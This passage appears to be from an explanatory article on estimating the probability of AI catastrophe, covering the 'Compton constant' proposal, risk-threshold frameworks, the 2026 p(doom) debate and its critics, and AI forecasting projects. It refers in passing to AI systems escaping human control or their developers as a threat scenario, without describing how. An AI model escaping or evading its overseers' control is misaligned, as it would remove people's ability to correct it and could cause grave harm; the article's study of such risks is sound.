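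In 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others examined whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. Arthur Compton later said that he had approved the first test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived press report, describes Max Tegmark's proposal that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Unlike Bethe's group, which had equations for heat loss in air, AI companies have no equations for loss of control, and they would have a strong interest in a low answer. Fouchier's estimate of one laboratory outbreak in 33 billion years illustrates the risk of letting people assess their own work.

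Koessler and colleagues propose, more modestly, that companies set a limit on risk, model the routes to harm, work out which AI abilities would push the risk over the limit, and test for those abilities. Finding them would trigger safety measures, so no decision would depend directly on a risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision, but would let companies take them into account. Setting the limit in advance would at least stop a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

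Even for smaller harms, risk limits can be too small to measure. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone obtains a biological weapon. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed without AI and the company wants to know whether its model raises this to 1.01%. A conventional trial would need about 16 million attempts in each group.

So far there are few risk limits to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores at least one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, a category that includes dangers far more ordinary than extinction. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that emerging safety practices for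 the most capable systems often don't match established risk management. Russell has asked governments to set a limit for each type of consequence, and only governments could give those limits public authority.

### The criticism of September 2026

Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% brought p(doom) to a huge audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days. Axios explains that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside hear a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

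Like the L.A. Times, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) shortened Hubinger's deadline, both moving it to 2030. The Irish Times also attributed the forecast to the "whistleblower", apparently confusing Hubinger with Coxon.

Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, and argues that combining baseless numbers only produces another. She is right that p(doom) is not based on measurement. But she goes too far in claiming that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, since experts in the XPT clearly outperformed the public on the questions that resolved. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. This may be true, since attention is limited, but it would be an argument against discussing extinction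 even if the probabilities were reliable.

Other critics reject the numbers but don't dismiss the fear behind them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but accepts that many people in the industry sincerely believe in it. It doubts that the warnings are marketing, because they could lead to pauses that would cost the companies dearly. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is just as scathing about the percentages and also advises readers not to dismiss the warnings as hype.

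Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what the forecasts are for. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Its forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless for strategy. Similarly, two officials could agree on 10% but need different policies, because one is thinking of engineered pathogens and the other of an AI system that escapes its developers. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures starts the serious conversation or helps people avoid it.

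He is less critical of a new project involving Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, which may be somewhat informative about larger ones. The systems give the largest disaster a probability below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

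The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which shows how hard it is to do without estimates. She also objects that the people who face most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor demand that a government justify its restrictions to the people they burden, and the same demand seems to apply to a company whose own staff put the chance of extinction above 10%.
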